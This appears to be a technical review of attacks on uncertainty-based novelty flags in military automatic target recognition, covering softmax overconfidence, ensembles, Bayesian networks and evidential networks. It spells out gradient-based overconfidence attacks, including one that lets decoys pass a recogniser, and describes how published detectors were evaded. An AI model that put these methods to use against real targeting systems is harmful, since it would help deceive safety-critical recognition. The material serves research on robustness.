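# Attacks that make military target recognition confident about unfamiliar or disguised objects

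## How an uncertainty score is used to flag an unfamiliar target

Automatic target recognition is the use of software to identify vehicles, ships or aircraft in camera or radar images. The software relies on a recogniser, a trained model (today nearly always a neural network) that assigns each detected object to one of a fixed list of classes. Much of the public research uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which images the ground by day or night and in any weather. The main benchmark for SAR recognition for more than 25 years has been MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, puts the accuracy of current networks on MSTAR at about 99 percent.

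That figure covers only the ten vehicles in the MSTAR training set, because every test image shows one of them. A sensor in the field will also pick up farm machinery, wrecks and types of armour for which nobody had training images. Objects of a kind absent from the training data are called out-of-distribution (OOD), or "unfamiliar", and objects of a kind the training data contains are called in-distribution, or "familiar".

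One remedy is to compute an uncertainty score for each answer. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system withholds the answer or refers the image to a person. This rule, called the novelty flag, helps only if the score is high for vehicle types the system was not trained on.

### Why the recogniser always returns a class

The last layer of a classification network produces one raw number per class, $z_1,\dots,z_K$. The softmax function turns these into probabilities,

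$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}},$$

and the class with the largest probability is the answer. The probabilities always sum to one, and the list has no entry for "none of these".

If the raw numbers are 5 for a T-72 tank, 1 for a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and 0 for a ZIL-131 truck, softmax gives the T-72 a probability of 0.98. If each number were 5 lower, as might happen with an object that matches all three classes less well, the T-72 would still get 0.98, because softmax depends only on the differences between the numbers. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) make the general point in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* that softmax confidence ranks the known classes against each other but doesn't test whether any of them fits.

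They measured the consequence on photographs of aircraft, with 50 aircraft variants in the training set and 50 others held back. Among the held-back aircraft that the classifier gave a confidence of at least 0.9, they counted how many a confidence threshold accepted as known. The share was 48 percent with ResNet50, an older image network, and 87 percent with the stronger DINOv2, even though the share of known aircraft that the system both accepted and labelled correctly rose from 10 to 50 percent. Each system ran at its default threshold, so the two shares do not come from equally strict flags, but the better recogniser did not solve the problem in this test.

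Shaya found something similar in radar, using ATRNet-STAR, a set of radar images of 40 civilian vehicle models taken from several downward angles. The training data showed thirty models at two angles and the other ten at only one, and Shaya tested the network at the angle the ten lacked. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, the network identified 9 percent of the images of the ten models correctly and labeled 89.5 percent as one of the thirty. Shaya calls these confident misidentifications, though the published figures count labels, not confidence scores. This is also a milder case than a vehicle type missing from the training data, because the network was trained on images of the ten models at another angle.

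The background adds to the problem. Shaya blanked out the vehicle in the MSTAR images, then trained and tested a network on the ground around it. The network still reached 73 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing. A recogniser that relies this heavily on the ground may well treat a new vehicle on a familiar field as familiar.

### From a score to a referral

The system compares the uncertainty score $u(x)$ of image $x$ with a threshold $\tau$. It accepts the answer if $u(x) \le \tau$ and otherwise rejects it or refers it to an analyst. Operators have to set $\tau$ mostly from familiar images because they have no good sample of unfamiliar ones. They might choose the value that flags 5 percent of familiar vehicles. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar objects but also sends more familiar ones to the analyst.

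*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the radar field, presents this as the way for a recogniser to warn of an unfamiliar target instead of being forced to give an answer. The arrangement has a weakness that Chen and colleagues describe for screening systems in general. If people review only the low-confidence cases, nobody checks an unfamiliar object that the recogniser labels with high confidence, and the next stage may act on the wrong label.

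Shaya proposes a referral rule that doesn't use the network's output. It compares the angle of the incoming image, which the operator always knows, with the nearest angle in the reference library for each candidate class, and defers to an analyst when the gap is large. This helps when the library lacks some angles of a known vehicle, but not when the vehicle is missing from the library. The options for detecting a missing vehicle are mostly scores computed from the image.

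### Confidence, entropy and mutual information

The simplest score is one minus the softmax confidence, $1-\max_k p_k$. Predictive entropy uses the whole list of probabilities:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k.$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely.

Both scores mix two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data: at low resolution two armoured vehicles may look the same, and no amount of further training would separate them. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data of the right kind would reduce it. An unfamiliar vehicle should raise the epistemic part. To estimate that part one needs several predictions for the same image, $p_1,\dots,p_M$, with average $\bar p$. Mutual information is the total entropy minus the average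 entropy of the separate predictions:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

Mutual information measures how much predictions disagree, so it stays low when they share a confident mistake. Consider an example with two classes and two predictions, with entropy measured in bits. If both predictions are 50:50, total and average entropy are both 1, so mutual information is 0. The image is ambiguous, but the predictions agree. If one prediction is 99:1 and the other is 1:99, total entropy is still 1 but average entropy is only 0.08, so mutual information is 0.92. If both predictions are 99:1 for the same class, total and average entropy are both 0.08, so mutual information is 0, whether the object is a real T-72 or something that neither prediction has any basis for.

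*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, argues that epistemic uncertainty ought to be highest on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, so any method that estimates it is also an OOD detector. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) argue that estimating epistemic uncertainty and detecting OOD inputs are less closely related than that. For a Bayesian model, mutual information is the expected extra error the model makes because it does not know the true parameters. The best possible OOD score is instead the ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, which measures how probable the image is under the unfamiliar distribution relative to the familiar one and does not depend on the recogniser's errors. When they tested fourteen methods on small photographs that had each been labelled by many people, OOD detection ranked the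 methods quite differently from a direct test of that extra error.

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also harder to separate in practice than in theory. Paplhám and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark of nineteen methods in which the two estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78. They caution against reading too much into this, because the true quantities will also be correlated if a model errs mostly on ambiguous images.

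### Four families of networks

An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same data, usually from different random starting weights. The average of their outputs is the ensemble's answer, and their disagreement is the uncertainty score. The training data leads the networks to give similar outputs on familiar images, and the hope is that nothing makes them agree on unfamiliar ones.

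A Bayesian network, as the term is used here, has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. The software draws many sets of weights, makes a prediction with each and applies the same entropy formulas as for an ensemble. Monte Carlo dropout, a popular approximation that needs less computation, switches off a random part of an ordinary network on each pass.

Evidential networks need only one forward pass to estimate uncertainty. The network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, and little total evidence means high uncertainty. Formally, the outputs define the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over class probabilities.

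A distance-based network scores its uncertainty about an image by how far the features it computes for that image lie from those of the training images. One such method, deep deterministic uncertainty, fits a bell-shaped density to the features of each class and treats low density as high uncertainty. This works only if different images also have different features, so the method's training includes a constraint meant to preserve the distances between images.

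### How to measure a novelty flag

Here is an invented test with eight images, sorted by uncertainty.

| Image | Uncertainty | Vehicle | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | unfamiliar | wrong |
| B | 0.8 | familiar | wrong |
| C | 0.7 | unfamiliar | wrong |
| D | 0.5 | familiar | right |
| E | 0.4 | familiar | right |
| F | 0.3 | unfamiliar | wrong |
| G | 0.2 | familiar | right |
| H | 0.1 | familiar | right |

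A threshold of 0.6 flags images A, B and C, so the rejection rate is 3 in 8, or 37.5 percent. Selective accuracy is the accuracy on the remaining answers. Four of the five are right, so it is 80 percent, compared with 50 percent before any rejection. Many benchmarks compute it only on familiar images, where rejection would raise accuracy from 80 to 100 percent. That calculation leaves out image F, an unfamiliar vehicle with low uncertainty.

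AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image has a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. The example has three unfamiliar and five familiar images, which make 15 pairs with one of each. The unfamiliar image has the higher score in 11 of these pairs, so AUROC is 0.73. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

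AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how many of the flagged images really are unfamiliar. A standard estimate of the area averages the share of unfamiliar images so far at each unfamiliar image in the list: 1 of 1 at A, 2 of 3 at C and 3 of 6 at F, which gives 0.72. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, recommends this measure when unfamiliar objects are rare, and the example shows why. If each familiar image were replaced with a hundred like it, AUROC would stay at 0.73, but the flag would send 102 images to the analyst, only two of them unfamiliar, and AUC-PR would drop to 0.34.

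### Performance in 2026 with no attacker

*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) introduces a software library of uncertainty methods and uses it to test 23 of them, the broadest recent comparison. The familiar images came from ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) or CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). "Near" unfamiliar images show classes that resemble the known ones, and "far" ones show something plainly different, such as surface textures. The table gives AUROC for an ordinary single network and for methods from the four families.

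| Method | Family | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | (baseline) | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Deep ensemble | ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | ensemble | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Bayesian neural network | Bayesian | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Bayesian | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
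| Evidential deep learning | evidential | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| Posterior network | evidential | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |
| Deep deterministic uncertainty | distance-based | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |

On the near ImageNet images, where unfamiliar objects resemble familiar ones, using ten networks hardly improves on using one. An AUROC of 0.783 means that when one familiar and one unfamiliar photograph are picked at random, the familiar one gets the higher uncertainty score more than a fifth of the time. The near case is probably the relevant one for target recognition, because a new tank looks more like a known tank than like a patch of fabric.

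Hofman and colleagues count the evidential models among the worst performers, and on ImageNet the posterior network does rank last of all the methods tested, barely above chance. The CIFAR-10 results are more mixed. Evidential deep learning beats the Bayesian network on both near and far images, but another evidential variant, the natural posterior network, scores 0.256 and 0.220, which means it was usually more certain about the unfamiliar images than about the familiar ones. The distance-based method's results also vary by dataset. It about equals the ensemble on CIFAR-10 but falls far behind it on near ImageNet images.

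The formula matters as well as the network. The credal wrapper in the table uses the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble. It takes the lowest and highest probability that any of the ten gives to each class, and scores epistemic uncertainty as the gap between the largest and smallest entropy those limits allow. Changing only the formula in this way raises AUROC in all four columns. A worse formula can lower AUROC by more than the credal wrapper raises it. With a measure that counts only disagreement about the top class, the ensemble's AUROC on near CIFAR-10 images falls from 0.901 to 0.799, because the score is zero whenever all ten networks pick the same class.

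The order changes again for selective prediction, where the task is to reject likely errors on familiar images. Hofman and colleagues measured the area under the curve of accuracy against rejection rate on ImageNet. The single network scored 0.927, close to the ensemble's 0.935, and the posterior network scored 0.879. For someone who needs one method for every task, they recommend a deep ensemble, or deep deterministic uncertainty if ten networks take too much compute.

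Those images are all photographs. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) tested radar images of ships in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*. Using two public datasets, they trained on two of three ship types (cargo, fishing and tanker) and treated the third as unknown. They reported the best result from six pretrained networks for each score, so their figures are somewhat generous. The distance to the nearest class centre in feature space gave AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.88, depending on the ship type and the dataset, while softmax confidence ranged from 0.42 to 0.75. With tankers as the unknown class, the distance score had the highest AUROC of all on one dataset (0.88) but was no better than chance on the other (0.48).

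Monte Carlo dropout's AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.52 throughout. This is weak evidence against Bayesian methods in general, because Awais and colleagues applied dropout only to a small classifier on top of a frozen network, so the features never varied. Accuracy on known ships is also a poor guide to how well the scores detect unknown ones, which is more worrying for an operator. On one dataset, the network separated the known types best (93 percent balanced accuracy) when cargo ships were the unknown class, but no score detected those cargo ships with an AUROC above 0.63.

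The gap between AUROC and AUC-PR also appears in real ship data. For fishing vessels in the OpenSARShip dataset, the best distance score had an AUROC of 0.84 but an AUC-PR of only 0.23. Averaged over thresholds, fewer than one in four flagged ships was a fishing vessel.

A stricter flag can always catch more unfamiliar targets, but it also rejects more familiar ones. Chen and colleagues built a detector that requires separate evidence for the class the network has picked. On the aircraft photographs, it accepted only 7 percent of the high-confidence unfamiliar aircraft, but it also rejected 70 percent of the familiar aircraft.

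### New, disguised and deceptive objects

The tests that produced these figures all used unfamiliar images chosen without regard to the score, but an opponent has no reason to choose that way. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes a semantic shift, which brings in a new class, from a covariate shift, which changes the appearance of the data while the classes stay the same.

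A vehicle type that entered service last year is new, but nobody designed it with the recogniser in mind. The benchmarks above approximate this case. A known tank under netting and branches is disguised, which is a covariate shift. The crew wants to escape notice, so if the netting produces a high uncertainty score, the flag has worked well enough, because a person then looks at the image. An object built to deceive, such as a decoy meant to pass for a known launcher, has a shape, paint or radar reflections that its designer chose for their effect on the recogniser. The same net could be a disguise or a deception, depending on whether the crew picked it to match the trees or someone optimised its pattern against a recogniser.

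Karunanayake and colleagues also formalize the deceptive case. Let $g(x)$ be 1 if the detector accepts $x$ as in-distribution and 0 if it flags it. The detector is robust if, for every change $\delta$ up to a size $\epsilon$ (the attack budget), $g(x+\delta)$ is still 1 for familiar inputs and 0 for unfamiliar ones. A label attack uses this budget to make the predicted class wrong, while an overconfidence attack uses it to lower the uncertainty score, whatever the predicted class, so that $g$ changes from 0 to 1 on an unfamiliar object.

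AUROC averages over pairs of images, whereas robustness in this sense depends on the worst case. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can fail to be robust on every unfamiliar image in the test set if some small change to each one lowers its uncertainty score below the threshold.

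## How an attack lowers the uncertainty of an unfamiliar object

An attacker who wants an unfamiliar vehicle to get past the novelty flag can treat the uncertainty score as a quantity to minimise. For an image $x$, the attacker looks for

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} u(x+\delta),$$

the change within the attack budget $\epsilon$ that gives the lowest score. The attack succeeds if $u(x+\delta^{*})$ is no higher than the flag's threshold $\tau$. Most of the experiments below limit how far any single pixel may move, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A budget of 8/255, for example, lets every pixel move by 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

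### Overconfidence, label and underconfidence attacks

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, set out this objective in general form and called it an overconfidence attack. A label attack has a different objective. It maximises the network's loss on the true class $y$,

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} -\log p_y(x+\delta),$$

and so presupposes that the list contains a true class. For an unfamiliar vehicle it doesn't. Every answer the recogniser can give is already wrong, and only the score keeps the system from accepting it.

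The reverse attack maximises $u$. Ledda and colleagues call it an underconfidence attack and class it as a threat to availability. If every ordinary truck goes to the analyst, the flag is useless. The two attacks can also reinforce each other, because an operator who raises the threshold to cope with the extra flags will let more unfamiliar objects through.

*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, a later paper from the same group (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024), considers attacks in both directions. It defines an image's uncertainty span as the range from the lowest to the highest score an attacker can reach within the budget. An unfamiliar image stays flagged under every overconfidence attack within that budget only if the lowest score is above $\tau$.

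Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, compared raising and lowering uncertainty in a small Bayesian network trained on handwritten digits. They raised the network's entropy on digits and lowered it on letters, which the network had never seen. Raising entropy was easier, but a change with a Euclidean length of 0.5 (the root of the summed squares of all pixel changes) nearly erased the difference in entropy between letters and digits. The network had only two hidden layers of ten neurons each, so the comparison may not hold for larger networks.

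Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, examined two detectors that shift an image slightly before scoring it. ODIN shifts the image to raise confidence, and PRO shifts it to lower confidence. They found that each detector resists attacks that push confidence in one direction but remains vulnerable to attacks that push it in the other.

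### What a label attack does to the score

A label attack can lower the uncertainty score even when it doesn't target that score. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports how well low softmax confidence separated attacked images from clean ones across 14 models. The AUROC was 0.370 at a budget of 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. At 8/255, the attacked image had higher confidence than the clean one in about 98 percent of pairs. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports that label attacks also lowered both accuracy and entropy on most of 16 datasets for CLIP, a model that matches images to text.

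*Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) tested label attacks on a classifier for landmines and unexploded ordnance that used Monte Carlo dropout to estimate uncertainty. The attacks made the classifier mislabel images, but they significantly raised its uncertainty instead of lowering it. The paper presents this as a sign that its uncertainty estimates can be used to flag unreliable predictions.

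The results probably differ because the attacks pushed images different distances past the decision boundary, though the models and scores also differ. Just past the boundary, two classes are nearly tied, so uncertainty is high. If the attack continues in the same direction, the model favors the new class more strongly and uncertainty falls. The landmine result therefore offers little reassurance against an attacker who targets the uncertainty score, since that attacker would push the image further.

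### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to search for $\delta^{*}$ is projected gradient descent. It is a white-box attack, which means that the attacker knows the model and its weights and can compute how each pixel affects the output. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, adapted it to unfamiliar images. Their procedure starts from the unaltered image and repeats four steps:

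1. Find the class $\hat y$ with the highest probability for the current image.
2. Compute, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise that probability.
3. Move every pixel a small distance $\eta$ in the helpful direction.
4. Project back into the budget: if a pixel has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, return it to the limit.

As a formula,

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x_t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \log p_{\hat y}(x_t)\big),$$

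where $\nabla_x$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, the sign function keeps only its direction for each pixel, and $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ is the projection. In practice the attacker also keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Zeng and colleagues used ten steps in their main tests, and Ledda and colleagues used 150 for most of their targets.

Raising one probability is enough to lower both entropy and disagreement, even though the formula includes neither. Entropy goes to 0 as $p_{\hat y}$ approaches 1, and so does mutual information, because it can't exceed the entropy of the average prediction. The networks can't disagree much when their average prediction is confident. If ten networks give a class an average probability of 0.99, none of them can give it less than 0.9, because the average would then be below 0.99 even if the other nine gave it 1.

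For a Bayesian network, the attacker averages over newly sampled weights at each step. If the attacker's objective is the squared distance between the average prediction and a target, the gradient is a product of two averages. Arce and colleagues show that the attacker then needs a separate sample of weights for each average to get an unbiased estimate of the gradient.

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) gives an example with a photograph of a chimpanzee. The network was trained to recognise the ten classes of CIFAR-10, which do not include chimpanzees, and to give low confidence on a large set of other images. It gave the original photograph low confidence. The researchers then searched for the alteration that would raise its confidence most, changing each pixel by at most 0.01, which they describe as hardly visible.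 The network became overconfident on the altered photograph.

### Three losses for the same objective

At each step, gradient descent reduces a quantity called the loss, which does not have to be the uncertainty score. Ledda and colleagues compared three losses for networks that make several predictions $p_1,\dots,p_S$ for an image, with average $\bar p$.

The minimum variance attack reduces the spread of the predictions directly:

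$$L_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\|p_s\|^2 - \|\bar p\|^2 .$$

Like mutual information, this loss is zero whenever all predictions are identical, so the attack can remove disagreement and leave the entropy high.

The auto-target attack reduces $-\log \bar p_c$, where $c$ is the most likely wrong class. Carlini and Wagner devised the idea in 2017 to get past a detector that rejected images with high dropout variance, but doing so required rather large changes to the image.

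The stabilising attack reduces $-\log \bar p_{\hat y}$, where $\hat y$ is the class that already has the highest average probability, whether or not that class is correct. This is the same loss used above with projected gradient descent, but applied to the average probability. In tests by Ledda and colleagues, the stabilising attack lowered entropy more effectively than the minimum variance attack because it pushes all predictions towards certainty about one class.

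The auto-target and stabilising attacks differ only in which class they push the image toward, but the auto-target attack makes uncertainty rise before it falls. For example, a network might give a familiar image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two classes, an entropy of 0.33 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). To make the second class the more likely one, the auto-target attack has to take the image through 50:50, where entropy is 0.69. Entropy then drops, reaching 0.06 when the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.99. The separate predictions also disagree more near the boundary between the classes, because their boundaries lie in slightly different places and some predictions switch class before others. The stabilising attack raises the first class's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 without approaching the boundary.

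Part of the early rise in uncertainty depends on which version of the image the attacker keeps. Ledda and colleagues saw the rise when their software kept versions that changed the predicted class, as label attacks usually do. When it kept the version with the lowest uncertainty so far, uncertainty fell steadily, but this kind of attack no longer requires a wrong label.

Every class is wrong for an unfamiliar object, so the most likely wrong class is also the most likely class, and the two attacks are the same. They differ again if the attacker wants a particular answer. If the recogniser's top class for a decoy is a truck, an attacker who wants it to pass for a missile launcher has to use part of the budget to cross the boundary between the two classes. Zeng and colleagues left the final class open because the path to a chosen class could be much longer.

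Arce and colleagues arrive at the same loss from another direction. Their attacker picks a target distribution over the classes and minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the prediction is from the target. If the target puts all its probability on class $k$, the divergence equals $-\log \bar p_k$, which is the stabilising loss when $k$ is the top class. If the target is uniform over $K$ classes, the divergence is, up to a constant,

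$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log \bar p_k ,$$

and minimising it raises uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues use this second loss for the underconfidence attack in their 2024 paper.

### A worked linear example

A recogniser with no hidden layers shows how changes too small to notice can add up. It computes one raw number per class as a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, $z_k = w_k \cdot x + b_k$. Suppose an unfamiliar vehicle gets the numbers 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 for three classes. Softmax gives the top class a probability of 0.45, and the entropy is 1.07 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three classes, so almost any uncertainty threshold would flag this image.

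To keep the arithmetic short, let the two rival classes have the same weights $w$ and differ only in their constants. The gap between the top class and rival $j$ is then

$$z_1 - z_j = (w_1 - w)\cdot x + b_1 - b_j .$$

The attacker brightens each pixel where $w_1$ is larger than $w$ and darkens it where $w_1$ is smaller. If every pixel moves by $\epsilon$, both gaps grow by

$$\epsilon \sum_{i} |w_{1,i} - w_i| .$$

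If an image has 10,000 pixels (100 by 100), the mean absolute weight difference is 0.05 and the attack changes each pixel by 0.01, each gap grows by $0.01 \times 10{,}000 \times 0.05 = 5$. The gaps rise from 0.4 and 0.6 to 5.4 and 5.6, which raises confidence to 0.99 and lowers entropy to 0.05 nats.

A change of 0.01 per pixel is about two and a half of the 255 steps in a digital image. If an attacker needs only 0.9 confidence, the gaps have to grow by 2.4, which takes a change of 0.0048 per pixel, or just over one step.

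Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If every weight difference has a magnitude of 0.05 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most contributions cancel, and the typical change in each gap is 0.05 instead of 5. An operator who checks that the score is stable under sensor noise has therefore learned little about its stability under attack.

In this example, projected gradient descent finds the best change in one step because the helpful direction for each pixel stays the same. In a deep network, that direction shifts as the image changes, so the attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. The weights here are invented, and how much a real network's gaps grow for a given budget must be measured by experiment.

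### Why confident regions exist far from the training data

In the linear example, a larger change always makes the recogniser more confident. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a widely used kind of deep network behaves the same way far enough from its training data.

Each neuron in a ReLU network replaces negative values with zero and passes positive values on unchanged. For any given input, some neurons are on (their output is positive) and the others are off (their output is zero). As long as that pattern stays the same, the network acts as a single linear function, $f(x) = Vx + a$. The input space therefore divides into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$.

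Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves it outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of a region stays inside it. The moving input can therefore never leave a region and return to it later. Since there are only finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one and remain there. In that last region, the gap between classes $k$ and $l$ is

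$$\alpha\,(v_k - v_l)\cdot x + a_k - a_l ,$$

where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for class $k$. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls ahead of all others in proportion to $\alpha$, so

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty} p_k(\alpha x) = 1 .$$

The theorem holds for almost every $x$, provided that no two classes have identical rows in $V$ in any region. Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network would almost always meet this condition.

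Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't help, because it divides all the raw numbers by a constant, and a larger $\alpha$ makes up for any constant. Rejecting low-confidence answers doesn't catch these inputs either, because their confidence is high. Hein and colleagues also show that a radial basis function network avoids the problem. Its outputs fade as the input gets farther from stored training points, so the probabilities become nearly equal far from the data.

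The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues therefore tested how much of the effect remains in valid images. They multiplied random noise by the smallest factor that produced 99.9 percent confidence, then clipped the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. The median factor was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10. On each of four datasets, confidence was still above 95 percent for at least 98.7 percent of the clipped images.

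This shows that confident regions exist among valid images that show nothing at all. An attacker needs such a region to lie within a small budget of changes to an image of a given tank, which this doesn't establish. The chimpanzee and the linear example are more relevant to that, though the mechanism is related because the gaps between classes change linearly with the input inside each region.

### How well the proposed remedy held up

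Hein and colleagues proposed two training methods to reduce this confidence. The simpler one, CEDA, adds noise images to the training data and trains the network to give every class the same probability on them. The stronger one, ACET, runs projected gradient descent from each noise image to find the nearby image on which the network is most confident, then trains the network to have low confidence on that image. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from three kinds of unfamiliar image.

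| Training | Noise | Attacked noise | Photographs of other classes, not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.827 | 0.035 | 0.856 |
| CEDA | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.850 |
| ACET | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.852 |

CEDA solved the problem for plain noise but left the network highly vulnerable to attacked noise. ACET solved it for both, without any loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. Neither method improved the detection of real photographs of other classes (from CIFAR-100), which are this test's closest equivalent to an unknown vehicle. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, which is a very large amount, and it was applied to noise, so the table doesn't show how well ACET would work on an attacked photograph of an unfamiliar object. With ACET, Hein and colleagues could still reach 99.9 percent confidence by scaling the noise further, as the theorem predicts.

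Bitterwolf and colleagues then used photographs. In the chimpanzee example, a network trained with ACET kept its confidence low on the altered image. This was a mild test, because the attack had optimised the image against a different network. Bitterwolf and colleagues also note that ACET offers no guarantee, since gradient descent during training may miss the most confident point. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) credit ACET with robustness, but with a reservation. They also broke two published defences with better adapted attacks, and take this as a reason to prefer proofs.

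Using several networks doesn't remove the far-away problem. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) extended the analysis to ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. They proved, under a mild condition on each network's weights, that confidence, variance, entropy and mutual information all settle at fixed values as one input feature goes to infinity, so none of these scores can keep rising with distance. The fixed value can still be high. If five networks are each fully certain, three of one class and two of another, mutual information is 0.67 nats, and the flag may well catch the object. Ulmer and Cinà suggest that this value depends on how much the networks disagree. In their experiments on synthetic data, an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ showed fewer regions of constant uncertainty.

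*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) shows, for two classes, that putting a probability distribution over only the last layer's weights reduces the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues found. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, explain why some of it can remain. Far from the data, the output's standard deviation and the gap between the class scores both grow in proportion to the distance, so confidence levels off below certainty but possibly still too high. Their extension makes the variance grow with the cube of the distance instead of the square, so uncertainty eventually outgrows the gap and the model becomes maximally uncertain.

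Meinke and colleagues changed the architecture instead. A separate network estimates the probability $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ that an image is familiar, and the final answer is

$$p(k\mid x) = p(k\mid x,\text{in})\,p(\text{in}\mid x) + \frac{1}{K}\big(1 - p(\text{in}\mid x)\big).$$

When $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ is close to zero, every class gets nearly the same probability, however confident the original recogniser is. A constraint on the last layer of the separate network makes confidence fall as an image gets farther from all the training data.

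A guarantee of low confidence far from the training data does not cover most attacks on unfamiliar vehicles, because they take place close to that data. An earlier design, CCU, added a model of the data's density to the recogniser and also had this guarantee, but it too became overconfident when Bitterwolf and colleagues tested it on the altered chimpanzee.

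## Ensembles and Bayesian networks under attack

Ensembles and Bayesian networks make several predictions for each image, and the disagreement among them serves as a score for how unfamiliar the object is. To keep this score low, an attacker needs a single change to the image that makes all the predictions agree. Researchers first found such changes in 2017, when the score was used to detect attacks that change the predicted label.

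### The dropout detector and its defeat

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) assumed that a label attack moves an image away from the training data, which should make a network less certain about it. They measured this uncertainty as the variance across 50 Monte Carlo dropout passes, each with a random half of the neurons in some layers switched off. They combined it with the density of training images around the new image in the network's feature space. Against four kinds of label attack, the combination had an AUROC of 0.93 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

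However, the variance did not always rise. On CIFAR-10, it exceeded that of the original image in 83 percent of cases when the attack stopped as soon as the label changed, but in only 4 percent when the same attack continued well past that point. The density score still caught most of the images from the longer attack, but a flag based only on disagreement has no such backup. Eight years later, the landmine classifier in *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* relied on the same rise in dropout uncertainty.

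Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated the detector within months. They rebuilt its variance test with 30 passes and a threshold of 0.02. The test caught 96 percent of the images from two older attacks on MNIST, with fewer than 1 percent false alarms. It also caught 75 percent of MNIST images and 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images from their own stronger attack when that attack made no attempt to evade it.

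Carlini and Wagner needed two attempts to evade the detector. They first added the variance to the attack's objective, as an extra class that the image had to avoid, but the detector still caught 60 percent of the results. They traced the failure to the scale of the variance. It depends on probabilities, which range over several orders of magnitude, so no single weight balanced it against the rest of the objective.

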